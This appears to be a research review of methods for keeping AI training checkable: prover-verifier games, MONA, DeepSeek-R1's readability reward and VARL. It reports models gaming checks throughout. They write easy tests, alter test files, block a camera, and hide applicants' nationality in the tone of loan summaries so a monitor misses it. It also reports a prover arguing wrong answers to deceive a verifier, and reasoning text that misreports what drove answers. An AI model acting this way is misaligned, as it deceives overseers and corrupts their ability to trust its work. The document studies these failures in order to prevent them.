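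Roytburg and colleagues then tested whether useful texts are also easier to check. They had a weak model read each text and flag any it judged wrong. The table shows how strongly usefulness correlated with the share of flagged texts that were actually wrong, for errors inserted by a larger model.

| Problems | Correlation | After allowing for length |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.90 | 0.84 |
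| Law-school logic puzzles | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.77 | −0.09 |

On the logic puzzles, more useful texts came with fewer false alarms, but the weak model did not catch more of the errors. On the science questions, the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that a reader can recheck a calculation from the page but needs to know some chemistry to recheck a fact about it. If so, clear writing by the prover does not make up for knowledge the verifier lacks. The study did not test people, and its correlations don't show that training for usefulness would make errors easier to find.

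A verifier that can ask questions may do better than one that reads a single text. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extended the game to several forms of exchange with one or more provers and tested them on comparing graphs and validating code. *Trust but Verify* (2026) instead has two existing language models question and answer each other without further training. The verifier sees the prover's claims and arguments but not its private reasoning. The method has no formal guarantee of completeness or soundness, because a prover may defend a wrong answer persuasively and a verifier may miss a valid objection.

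*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports how well such a verifier resists deception. The prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given the correct answers to 198 graduate-level science questions and argued for wrong ones over up to 12 rounds. The verifier, a smaller model called Claude Haiku 4.5, was not warned about the deception. It accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). When the prover also knew it was arguing with a smaller model and was instructed to keep up a convincing defence, the verifier accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance. According to the paper, these rates cover only two ways of deceiving and are not an upper bound on what another prover could achieve. In particular, neither prover was trained against the verifier, which is how the sneaky provers of 2024 found their most effective errors.

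## MONA and DeepSeek-R1: judging steps and keeping reasoning readable

In a prover–verifier game, the verifier judges only the finished solution. Two projects from 2025 applied human judgement to the work leading to the result. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained systems to take only steps that look useful to an overseer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write its reasoning so that people can read it.

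### Credit for a step

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is about reward hacking that takes several steps, at least two of which are necessary but not sufficient by themselves. For example, a system might write tests that are correct but too easy, then write code that does little more than pass them. Developers usually penalise reward hacking once they notice it, but that doesn't help with hacking that goes unnoticed.

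Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with everything that follows it. In situation sᵢ, training favours the action a that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + E[ γ · r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² · r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ],

where r is the reward and γ makes later rewards count for less. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", drops the later rewards and favours the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a).

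Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer must not base this estimate on what the action led to. The system can still learn long plans, but only from the overseer's foresight. In their announcement of the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say the aim is to build agents whose long-term plans follow strategies people can predict.

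Suppose a system has two steps to fix a bug. In the first, it can either write a test that reproduces the crash or rename a folder for no reason the overseer can see. The overseer gives the test 0.3 and the renaming 0.1, and neither earns any other immediate reward. In the second step, the system writes a patch, and its reward is the share of tests reported as passed. This share averages 0.6 if the system wrote the test in the first step. If it renamed the folder, the test program can't find the tests and reports a perfect score.

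| First step | Overseer's approval | Reward at the second step | Credit in ordinary training (γ = 1) | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the crash | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Rename the folder | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

With ordinary training, the agent learns to rename the folder because the later reward outweighs the overseer's ratings. With MONA, it learns to reproduce the crash. The overseer only has to see no point in renaming the folder, and doesn't have to work out what renaming it does.

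### Easy tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In the two settings that used language models, both kinds used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted toward the first.

In the first setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct and valid, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the system learned to write easy tests and code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on better tests that the researchers held back. The system trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on the held-back tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had to tell the model that it was a bad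 programmer, so the setting is somewhat artificial.

The second setting was a loan office. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the made-up data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

Ordinary training taught the system to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year, spent $61,113 and wanted to borrow $5,000. The data marked her for acceptance, and the system wrote that the loan was relatively small compared with her income. The data marked an otherwise identical English applicant for rejection, and the system wrote that the low margin "needs careful consideration". The monitor almost never objected. When the researchers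 changed only the nationalities, the ordinarily trained system's decisions became much worse, which shows that it was using them. The change made no difference to the system trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the hiding. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed the information through tone. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject, so training had few open mentions to reinforce.

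The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box the system pushes into the hole earns a point, but the camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but a system can score twice by first pushing a box in front of the camera to block its view. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original researchers' released data. Under ordinary training, 91.5% of cases showed reward hacking and 7.7% showed the intended behaviour. Under MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Because this analysis checks the published result against its own data, it is not an independent replication.

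### Good plans that nobody foresees

MONA treats harmful and excellent plans the same way if the overseer doesn't understand them. In the bug-fixing example, suppose renaming the folder were a clever way to reorganise the program, and every patch really worked afterwards. The numbers would be the same, and using MONA would lose 0.4 of real performance at the second step.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this drawback with a move by AlphaGo, a Go program trained partly by self-play. The 37th move of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move in advance, so MONA would be very unlikely to learn it. None of the three settings contains a plan like this, so the experiments don't show how much performance MONA would lose on a task that depends on one.

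To test the effect of an overseer's poor foresight in the grid, the researchers added random errors to the approval and varied how many future steps of reward counted. With larger errors, the system needed to look further ahead to solve the task, but looking further ahead also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with large errors, the system could solve the task without hacking at some intermediate setting. In a real task, designers might not know which setting that is, since they may be unable to detect the hacking.

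Heath replaced the grid's perfect approval with models that had learned to predict intended and hacking behaviour. The best version never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. He attributes this low rate mainly to too little training, as his runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study.

How closely MONA keeps a system to steps a person could imitate depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the most restrictive version, overseers imagine finishing the task themselves and approve an action only if it would help them do so, which means they must be able to carry out the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the right choice will more often be a looser version, in which overseers judge how useful an action would be if the system carried on from there. A person then has to see why the step helps but needn't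 be able to do the rest. This is close to Christiano's approval-directed training, which the MONA paper cites as an earlier form of the idea.

At the other extreme, the overseer rates how the plan turned out, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Even moving partway toward this can undo the protection. When the researchers rated loan summaries by the decisions a fixed model made from them, the system went back to hiding nationality in the summaries.

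MONA can also outperform the person it learns from. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for an action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, always taking the action with the highest total of reward and approval earns at least as much as the expert does. For example, the programmer repairs the code 90% of the time and edits the test 10% of the time. If a repair is worth 1 and an edited test 0, a perfect copy of the programmer averages 0.9, while MONA repairs the code every time and averages 1. The proof assumes that the approval is exact and that the reward measures what the designers want.

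MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the system could still write code that recognises each expected test and returns its answer. It also has an incentive to make a single action look more useful than it is, because the overseer's rating is part of its reward. Designers therefore have to keep steps small enough to evaluate, which becomes harder as systems can do more in each one. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose hacks they think are detectable and do limited harm.

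### Reasoning that people could not read

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) began by training a model without restricting how it reasoned, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what it could discover. They took a model that had only been pretrained and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. They rewarded this model, R1-Zero, for correct answers and for marking off its reasoning from the answer, regardless of what the reasoning contained.

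R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning grew longer and included more checking and revising, but the text was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Kirchner and colleagues had seen a similar loss of readability when they trained a prover for correctness alone.

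For the next model, R1, DeepSeek prepared thousands of readable examples. The researchers collected R1-Zero's reasoning on a range of problems and kept the readable attempts that reached the correct answer. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a natural, conversational style. A language model then used the rewritten examples as a guide for producing more, and people checked the results. The examples presented a machine's solutions in a person's style, whereas demonstrations usually record a person solving the problem.

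DeepSeek fine-tuned the pretrained model on the examples and then applied reinforcement learning with an additional reward:

language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the reasoning).

The language reward is the fraction of words in the target language, so if 950 of 1,000 words are in English and the target is English, the reward is 0.95. DeepSeek added this to the other rewards. On a maths problem, where a correct answer gets 1 and an incorrect one gets 0, a correct solution written half in Chinese gets 1.5 from the two rewards combined, and an incorrect solution written entirely in English gets 1.

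The language reward can still have a strong effect on problems that the model already solves. DeepSeek's algorithm compares 16 attempts at the same problem and weights each by its advantage, which is

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose all 16 attempts are correct, with half entirely in English and half 98% in English. The average language reward is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training then makes the all-English attempts more probable because of a 2% difference in wording.

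### What one language costs

Guo and colleagues tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model derived from R1. The reward kept the share of words in the target language stable during training, whereas without it the model increasingly mixed languages. Performance with the reward was about the same on mathematics and slightly lower on coding. They plot the coding loss as a curve but don't state its size. The test also doesn't show how the reward affected the performance of R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters.

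R1's scores at successive stages are less informative about the cost than they appear.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese national maths olympiad | Graduate-level science | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuned on readable examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
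| Final R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The large drop in the second row is mostly because DeepSeek trained that version from the original pretrained model, without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues attribute its weakness to the small number of examples. The final model beat R1-Zero on AIME and coding but scored lower on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. Readability may account for some of that gap, but the two models also differed in training data and other rewards.

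The measured loss looks much smaller than the accuracy that ordinary prover–verifier training loses in making solutions checkable. But DeepSeek's requirement was also much weaker. Its language reward depends on which language the words are in, regardless of their meaning, so a page of English nonsense would score 1.

### Mixing languages as training grows

Independent researchers have since examined when models mix languages and whether it helps. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave models 500 maths problems in English and Chinese. The table shows how often the models switched languages on the Chinese versions.

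| Model | Problems with a switch | Text in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, pretrained only | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned and trained on human preferences | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, trained with automatic checks | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B, a later version | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| R1 | 27.1% | 0.38% |

In the Qwen family, fine-tuning on human-selected answers and training on preferences reduced language mixing, but reinforcement learning with automatic checks greatly increased it. Li and colleagues also compared successive versions of a smaller model during this reinforcement learning and found that mixing increased gradually. Attempts that mixed languages tended to score better than other attempts at the same problem, so the algorithm reinforced them. The later version of QwQ mixes languages much less, which they suggest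 may be because its developers added a reward like DeepSeek's.

They found fewer switches in R1-Zero than in R1, which contradicts DeepSeek's account. They suggest this may be because they generated text by always taking the most probable next word. But R1 wrote less than half as much of its text in the other language as R1-Zero did (last column). DeepSeek's reward measures the share of words, not the number of switches, so by roughly that measure R1 was more consistent than R1-Zero, as DeepSeek intended.

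To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from using English on the Chinese problems. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction improved its results on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. The experiment shows that mixing can be useful to a model that has learned to mix. It doesn't measure how much accuracy a model would lose if it were trained to use one language from the beginning. That loss may be smaller, because the model would have a chance to adapt.

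Other results suggest that the effect on accuracy depends heavily on which language a model has to use. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025), a study of 15 languages, reports that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script improved accuracy. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports a clear loss of accuracy when models reason only in Korean. In most cases, the best method was to reason in English while keeping names and key terms in Korean. Making reasoning readable for a Korean reader who doesn't know English would therefore reduce accuracy more than making it readable for an English reader.

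Mixing languages may itself bring only a small benefit. *x1* (2026), a study of a model that chooses which language to reason in, compared answers that mixed languages more after training with answers that mixed them less. On multilingual school maths, the net gain was 0.26% for answers with more mixing and 0.21% for those with less. On multilingual competition maths, the gains were 0.85% and 0.11%. These are correlations, so a difference in problem difficulty between the two groups could also explain them.

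Readability depends on more than language, but there is less evidence about the other factors. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) followed the reasoning of two small models, with 20 and 50 million parameters, as they learned to solve puzzles by reinforcement learning. The models wrote their reasoning as explicit sequences of moves, so the researchers could rebuild each search as a tree. The reasoning improved during training, though the models mainly considered more alternatives and did not look further ahead. On harder puzzles, training brought out correct moves that had been missing but also reinforced some wrong ones. More training need not make reasoning less readable, at least when the format prevents a model from using a private shorthand, but large language models write freely and could develop one.

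Roytburg and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to weaker ones. Another difficulty they point out is that a text can be coherent from line to line and still leave out a step that only a strong model can supply, so its readers would recognise every word but be unable to continue the argument. Their study compares finished models and doesn't follow any of them through training.

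### Readable text and the process behind it

A readable explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. *TRACE* (2026) summarises three earlier findings. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that written reasoning can misreport the factors that determined the answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that the answer could stay the same when they cut the reasoning short or corrupted it, which suggests that the model did not depend on the text. Chen and colleagues later gave reasoning models hints and found that models that used a hint mentioned it less than half the time.

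The loan experiment shows that a text can be readable and still conceal what matters. The summaries were in plain English, so DeepSeek's language reward would have given them the highest score, and the decision in the second step did depend on them. Yet neither the monitor nor an ordinary reader of a single summary would have learned that the applicant's nationality had determined its tone. The researchers found this out by changing the nationality and comparing the results.

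Wang and colleagues found that the mixture of scripts in a model's reasoning closely matched the mixture in its internal representations. This suggests that the choice of language reflects something about how the model works, but it doesn't show that the model carried out the steps it wrote down.

Readability also doesn't show that a person could have reasoned in the same way. Conversely, mixed-language reasoning can be human-imitable without being readable to a particular overseer, since bilingual people mix languages too. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model writing in Chinese used the English word "undefined" for a division by zero because the usual Chinese terms are more ambiguous. A bilingual mathematician might easily do the same, but a reader who knew only Chinese could not follow it.

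Conversely, people may be able to follow reasoning that they could not have produced, just as Go players could eventually explain AlphaGo's move. The style of R1's reasoning is especially weak evidence of how the model works, because DeepSeek shaped that style when preparing its examples. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I", which DeepSeek chose because users find it more engaging. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may lead users to trust the model too much. They say the lifelike reasoning mainly reflects their own design choices and is not a sign that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

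## VARL: correctness combined with looking human-made

DeepSeek could reward a model for keeping to one language because a program can count words, but no such simple program can measure whether a patch looks like a developer's work or a story has a natural tone. Damani and colleagues train a discriminator to learn such qualities from demonstrations and combine its output with an automatic check for correctness. They call the method VARL, short for "verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning".

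Developers can fine-tune a model on demonstrations and then apply reinforcement learning with a check for correctness. Because the second stage rewards only the result, the model can lose the style it learned from the demonstrations. VARL uses feedback on both correctness and looking human-made at every step of reinforcement learning.

### A reward with two factors

For a task x and an output y, the reward is

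reward = c(y) · D( φ(y), x ).

Here c(y) is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails. The feature map φ selects or describes the part of the output that the discriminator receives, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that this material came from the demonstrations. A passing patch with a D of 0.4 gets a reward of 0.4, and any failing patch gets 0, however human it looks.

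Each training step goes as follows:

1. The imitator writes eight outputs for each of 128 tasks, and the check marks each one as passing or failing.
2. The discriminator scores the passing outputs, which gives the rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning makes outputs more probable if their reward is above the average for the same task, and less probable if it is below.
4. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and passing outputs.

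The discriminator and the imitator start from the same language model, but the discriminator has an added layer that outputs a probability. Only the discriminator trains for the first 20 steps. It never trains on failing outputs, because the probability it gives them doesn't affect the reward. Training on them could let it do well by recognising obvious mistakes, and it would learn less about how correct machine-made outputs differ from human ones.

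Two further measures address the instability common in adversarial training. Half of the machine-made examples come from the imitator's latest passing outputs, and the other half are a random sample of all its passing outputs so far, so that the discriminator can still detect an old trick if the imitator returns to it. The discriminator also stops training whenever it classifies at least 80% of the latest batch correctly, so that it doesn't get too far ahead of the imitator. Damani and colleagues say these measures reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

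### What the discriminator may see

The feature map determines which differences training can remove. In bug fixing, Damani and colleagues delete the model's reasoning and give the discriminator only the finished program. For stories, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite writes a short analysis of each story under five headings, such as plot and style, and the discriminator reads the analysis instead of the story.

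In a test without this step, a discriminator that read the stories themselves relied heavily on their length. The length of the imitator's stories then fluctuated widely during training, and the model that judged their quality gave them lower scores. The analyses remove such superficial cues, but the instructions ask Gemini to comment on plot holes, emotional impact and originality. If Gemini usually describes human stories as more original, the discriminator will reward originality, which isn't quite the same as reading like a person's work.

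A feature map can also omit information the discriminator needs. In one of VARL's tests, the discriminator receives both a program file and a test file. If it received only the program, it could not detect that the model had altered the tests. In bug fixing, the discriminator receives only the patch, so it cannot tell whether the patch came from careful diagnosis or from thousands of random edits.

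### How far correctness comes first

Damani and colleagues argue that multiplying the two rewards makes correctness the primary objective. This is true for a single output in the sense that a correct one always earns more than an incorrect one. But over many outputs, multiplying the rewards also trades correctness against human-likeness.

Let α be the share of the model's outputs that pass, π(z) the distribution of features z among those passing outputs, and ρ(z) the distribution among the demonstrations. The expected reward is

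α · Σ π(z) · D(z).

(Damani and colleagues write π for all of the model's outputs, but the formula holds in general only for those that pass.) With the optimal discriminator from the adversarial game, D(z) = ρ(z)/(ρ(z) + π(z)), the second factor becomes

A = ½ − ¼ · Σ ( ρ(z) − π(z) )² / ( ρ(z) + π(z) ).

The sum in this formula is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is 0 when the distributions match and 2 when they do not overlap. A therefore measures closeness to the demonstrations on a scale from 0 to ½.

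Suppose programmers always make small patches. The table compares three models whose passing outputs are either small patches or rewrites of the whole program, in different proportions.

| Pass rate | Small patches among passing outputs | Closeness A | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | All | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 80% | Two-thirds | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 80% | One-third | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The second model scores higher than the first because its higher pass rate outweighs its lower human-likeness. The third has the same pass rate as the second but scores lower than the first, so human-likeness can outweigh a 30-percentage-point difference in pass rate. A 10% relative fall in either factor lowers the score by the same amount.

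The product needs no coefficient to balance the two goals, which Damani and colleagues count as an advantage. But leaving out the coefficient in effect gives the two factors equal weight. A designer who wanted correctness to count for more could, for instance, replace D with its square root.

The discriminator also affects how strongly training rewards correctness. Suppose four of eight attempts at a task pass. If the discriminator gives each passing attempt a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 0.25 above the average. If it gives each a probability of 0.05, their rewards are only 0.025 above the average, so the push towards passing outputs is ten times weaker. DeepSeek's algorithm would cancel this difference by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, but VARL leaves out that step. The weaker push is useful when the passing outputs are hacks, but it would equally discourage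 a correct and valuable method that no demonstrator had used.

### Turning a probability into a reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* and its successors also have to convert a discriminator's output into a reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* notes that researchers have largely overlooked this step, although it affects training. Damani and colleagues compared four conversion formulas in theory, then used the probability D itself as the reward in all their experiments.

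One alternative is the log odds, ln(D/(1 − D)). With an ideal discriminator, the second factor is then the negative of the KL divergence of the model from the demonstrations, so it is never positive. If the divergence is 0.5, a model that passes half the time scores −0.25 and one that passes 80% of the time scores −0.40, so training would penalise the model for fixing more bugs.

GAIL's own reward in this notation is −ln(1 − D), which is never negative but has no upper limit, whereas the plain probability D cannot exceed 1. An output with D = 0.999 would get a reward of 6.9, ten times as much as one with D = 0.5, so a few outputs could dominate a training step.

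### Three experiments

Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| | Bug fixing | Stories | Arithmetic with a flawed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the demonstrations | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the demonstrations |
| Training examples | 22,000 human patches | 25,000 stories from Reddit | 15,000 solutions by another model |
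| Test examples | 500 | 200 | 800 |
| Check | Unit tests | A language model prefers the story to a human one | Tests that the model can alter |
| Result | Accuracy rose from 50% to 65% | Win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22% | True accuracy rose from 20% to 60% |

In each case, they compared VARL with fine-tuning alone, reinforcement learning with the check alone, and reinforcement learning with the discriminator alone.

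**Bug fixing.** The programs were submissions to programming competitions, each paired with a person's correction. The researchers measured the size of each model's edits by counting the tokens inserted or deleted. VARL was about as accurate as training on the tests alone, and the sizes of its edits closely matched those of the human patches. The model trained on tests alone learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. Fine-tuning and discriminator-only training kept the edits small but improved accuracy little. Damani and colleagues suggest that the size of an edit is directly visible in a demonstration, but a model has to infer what makes the edit correct.

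One of the test programs contained two mistakes. It stored the result of Python's sort command, which rearranges a list but returns nothing, and it used ^ for powers where Python requires **. The fine-tuned model fixed only the second mistake. The model trained on tests alone replaced the program with a short new one, which was also wrong. VARL's model fixed both mistakes and changed almost nothing else. But its written reasoning mentioned only a possible problem with sorting or with the way the program arranged the numbers. VARL doesn't train this reasoning to look human or to explain the patch.

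Edit size is a narrow measure of human-likeness, and a designer could penalise large edits without a discriminator. VARL should have a greater advantage for qualities that nobody knows how to measure, which is why the story experiment matters.

In the story experiment, the "automatic check" was subjective. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared each story with a human one during training, and a stronger model, GPT-5.5, made the final comparisons using different instructions. GPT-5.5 also labelled 200 stories from each source for 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing, so the researchers could compare how often each label occurred.

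Training only for the judge's approval gave a slightly higher win rate than VARL but made the stories much more alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other sources. VARL kept the mix of features much closer to that of the human stories. Fine-tuning made the stories worse than the original model's, because they lost coherence and fell into repetitive loops. Damani and colleagues attribute this to small errors compounding, as Ross and his co-authors described in behavioural cloning.

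A win rate of 22% still means that the judge, GPT-5.5, preferred the human story in most comparisons. No people compared the stories, and a language model's preference is an uncertain substitute for theirs. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), models chose between published sections of scientific papers and versions written by AI. They preferred the AI versions in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. When a model scored the sections against criteria that another model had written, the AI version won every time. GPT-5.5 did not favour machine-written stories in the same way, but these results are a reason not to treat the rise from 2% to 22% as a measure of what readers would prefer.

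**Arithmetic.** The third task comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target, using each number once. For example, it can make 56 from 2, 29 and 54 by writing 54/2 + 29. It receives one file for its solution and another that contains the test, and it returns both. The model is supposed to leave the test file alone, but it can make any answer pass by altering the test. The researchers can measure this cheating exactly by running the solution against the original test.

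The model trained on the flawed check alone soon stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote the test instead. VARL's true accuracy came close to that of a model trained on the original test, which that model could not alter. Hacking became more common around step 30 of VARL's training, then fell back almost to zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacking was common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the model's work, which removed the reward for it.

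### Multiplying or adding

The researchers also tried adding the discriminator's probability to the result of the check instead of multiplying the two. This made little difference in bug fixing, but adding was much less effective than multiplying at preventing hacking in the arithmetic task.

To see why, suppose the discriminator gives hacked outputs a probability of 0.02 and honest ones 0.5, whether or not the honest ones are correct. A hack always passes the flawed check.

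| Strategy | Average reward with the product | Average reward with the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the test | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Solve honestly, 20% correct | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Solve honestly, 60% correct | 0.30 | 1.10 |

With the sum, honest work earns more reward than hacking only once the model is good at arithmetic. Early in training, the model is not yet good at it, so it learns to hack and never gets the practice it needs. With the product, honest work earns more reward from the beginning. A sum could also work if the discriminator's output had enough weight, but the designers would have to find the right weight, and too high a value would reward failed attempts that look human-made.

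In bug fixing, the two goals rarely conflict in this way. A small edit is more likely to look human and can also be correct, so the model can earn both rewards.

### Why the KL penalties failed

To compare VARL with a KL penalty, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the arithmetic model on the demonstrations, then trained it on the flawed check with a penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned version. They tried penalty weights β of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The hacking rate stayed above 96% at every weight, compared with 1% for VARL. In the story task, even the strongest penalty left the stories less human-like than VARL's, and it also limited the win rate.

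Their explanation is that a KL penalty works token by token, while the discriminator evaluates the complete output. A hacked answer can reuse most of the words and code of an honest one, so each token may look ordinary even though the whole answer is plainly a hack.

This is only part of the reason. The KL divergence for a complete answer is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so the penalty does cover the whole answer. The more basic problem is that the penalty depends on how probable an answer was before training, regardless of whether the answer is honest. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's earlier probability by exp(reward/β), as in the piKL formula for board games. An honest solution and a hack both pass the flawed check and earn a reward of 1, so both become more probable by the same factor.

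Suppose the fine-tuned model hacks a hard problem 2% of the time, solves it honestly 1% of the time and otherwise fails. With β = 0.01, the best policy hacks 67% of the time and solves it honestly 33% of the time. With β = 0.3, it hacks 31% of the time, solves it honestly 15% of the time and fails the rest of the time. The stronger penalty makes failures common again, but hacks remain twice as common as honest solutions. Real training can do worse than this ideal, because altering the test works on every problem, while each honest solution has to be found separately.

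Damani and colleagues also tested only small weights. With β = 0.01, a model that goes from hacking 2% of the time to hacking every time loses only 0.01 · ln 50, or about 0.04, from a reward of 1. Their results do not show how a much stronger penalty would perform, though the formula suggests it would mostly suppress honest solutions along with hacks.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, had already argued for using a discriminator to limit reward hacking. They observe that a flawed reward usually tracks the designers' real goal as long as behaviour stays ordinary. For example, average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow when people drive normally, but a system that optimises it may raise the average in ways that make journeys longer. They define reward hacking as optimising such a measure and getting worse results, by the real goal, than the ordinary behaviour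 did.

To guard against reward hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the difference between the occupancy measures of the policy being trained and a baseline policy, which they estimate with a discriminator, as GAIL does. The usual KL penalty compares only the actions chosen in a given situation, so it can miss small changes in action that lead to very different situations. They prove that optimising the flawed reward minus a suitable occupancy penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the real goal, and that a reward which tracks the goal more closely needs a smaller penalty. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and language-model training, their method did better on the real goal than penalties on actions. These results independently support using discriminators against reward hacking, although the designer chooses the baseline, which need not be a person.

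### Demonstrations that also cheat

The arithmetic demonstrations came from OpenAI's model o4-mini, and 10% of them were hacks. The experiment therefore tests whether VARL can imitate a model that hacks less often, and provides little evidence about imitating people. The paper is a preprint, and the abstract of another version by Damani and colleagues, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, does not mention this experiment.

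The 1% hacking rate is better than the objective itself would predict. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time and a hack always passes. With an ideal discriminator, training settles where the two strategies pay equally, which means

D(hack) = 0.6 · D(honest).

If 10% of the demonstrations are hacks, this happens when hacks make up about 21% of the model's passing outputs, or about 14% of all its attempts. At lower rates, hacks look too much like a part of the demonstrations that the model produces too rarely, so an ideal discriminator would reward the model for producing more of them.

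The real discriminator may have distinguished o4-mini's hacks from the imitator's own. The random sample of old outputs may also have kept exposing it to the hacks from around step 30. Or hacks may have started earning reward again, but the imitator produced too few of them for training to reinforce. The last possibility is the most worrying, because hacking could then return in a longer run. A test with different shares of hacked demonstrations would help settle the question, but nobody appears to have published one, or any other direct follow-up to VARL.

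Khalifa and colleagues tried simpler remedies on the same task. Only about 1.2% of the passing solutions they collected from o4-mini were hacks, but a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the whole collection hacked more than 96% of the time after reinforcement learning. When they removed the hacks before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, and true accuracy reached about 78%, the highest of any condition they tested.

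They also subtracted a penalty whenever the model hacked. Every hack in this task involves altering a file, so a program can find hacks by comparing the returned files with the originals. The penalty kept hacking below 20% while true accuracy continued to improve. Telling the model not to alter the tests also reduced hacking, but the stricter version of this instruction cut true accuracy to zero.

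Their model was more than twice the size of the one in Damani and colleagues' experiment, so the accuracies aren't directly comparable. But the simple remedies seem sufficient for a hack this obvious. A discriminator should be more useful when the designers don't know in advance what a hack will look like, since it needs only examples of good work. It still has to detect the hack, though. An altered test file is easy to notice, but the loan summaries in the MONA experiments hid an applicant's nationality in their tone, and a discriminator might have accepted them as ordinary writing.

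### Other additions to a correctness check

Developers can supplement a check without using demonstrations. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes doing this with a reward model trained on preferences or with a language model that checks whether an answer does what the user intended. According to the paper, both require running another model throughout training, which takes more memory and computation. VARL has the same drawback and must also keep training its extra model. Neither alternative measures whether a person could have written the answer.

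*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) has the setup most similar to VARL's. It also trains a discriminator alongside a model that is rewarded for correct answers, but its discriminator judges whether each slice of the model's reasoning is logically sound. VARL's discriminator isn't given that reasoning. However, *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* rewards sound steps whether or not a person would have taken them. Nobody appears to have trained a model by rewarding correct answers whose reasoning also looks human.

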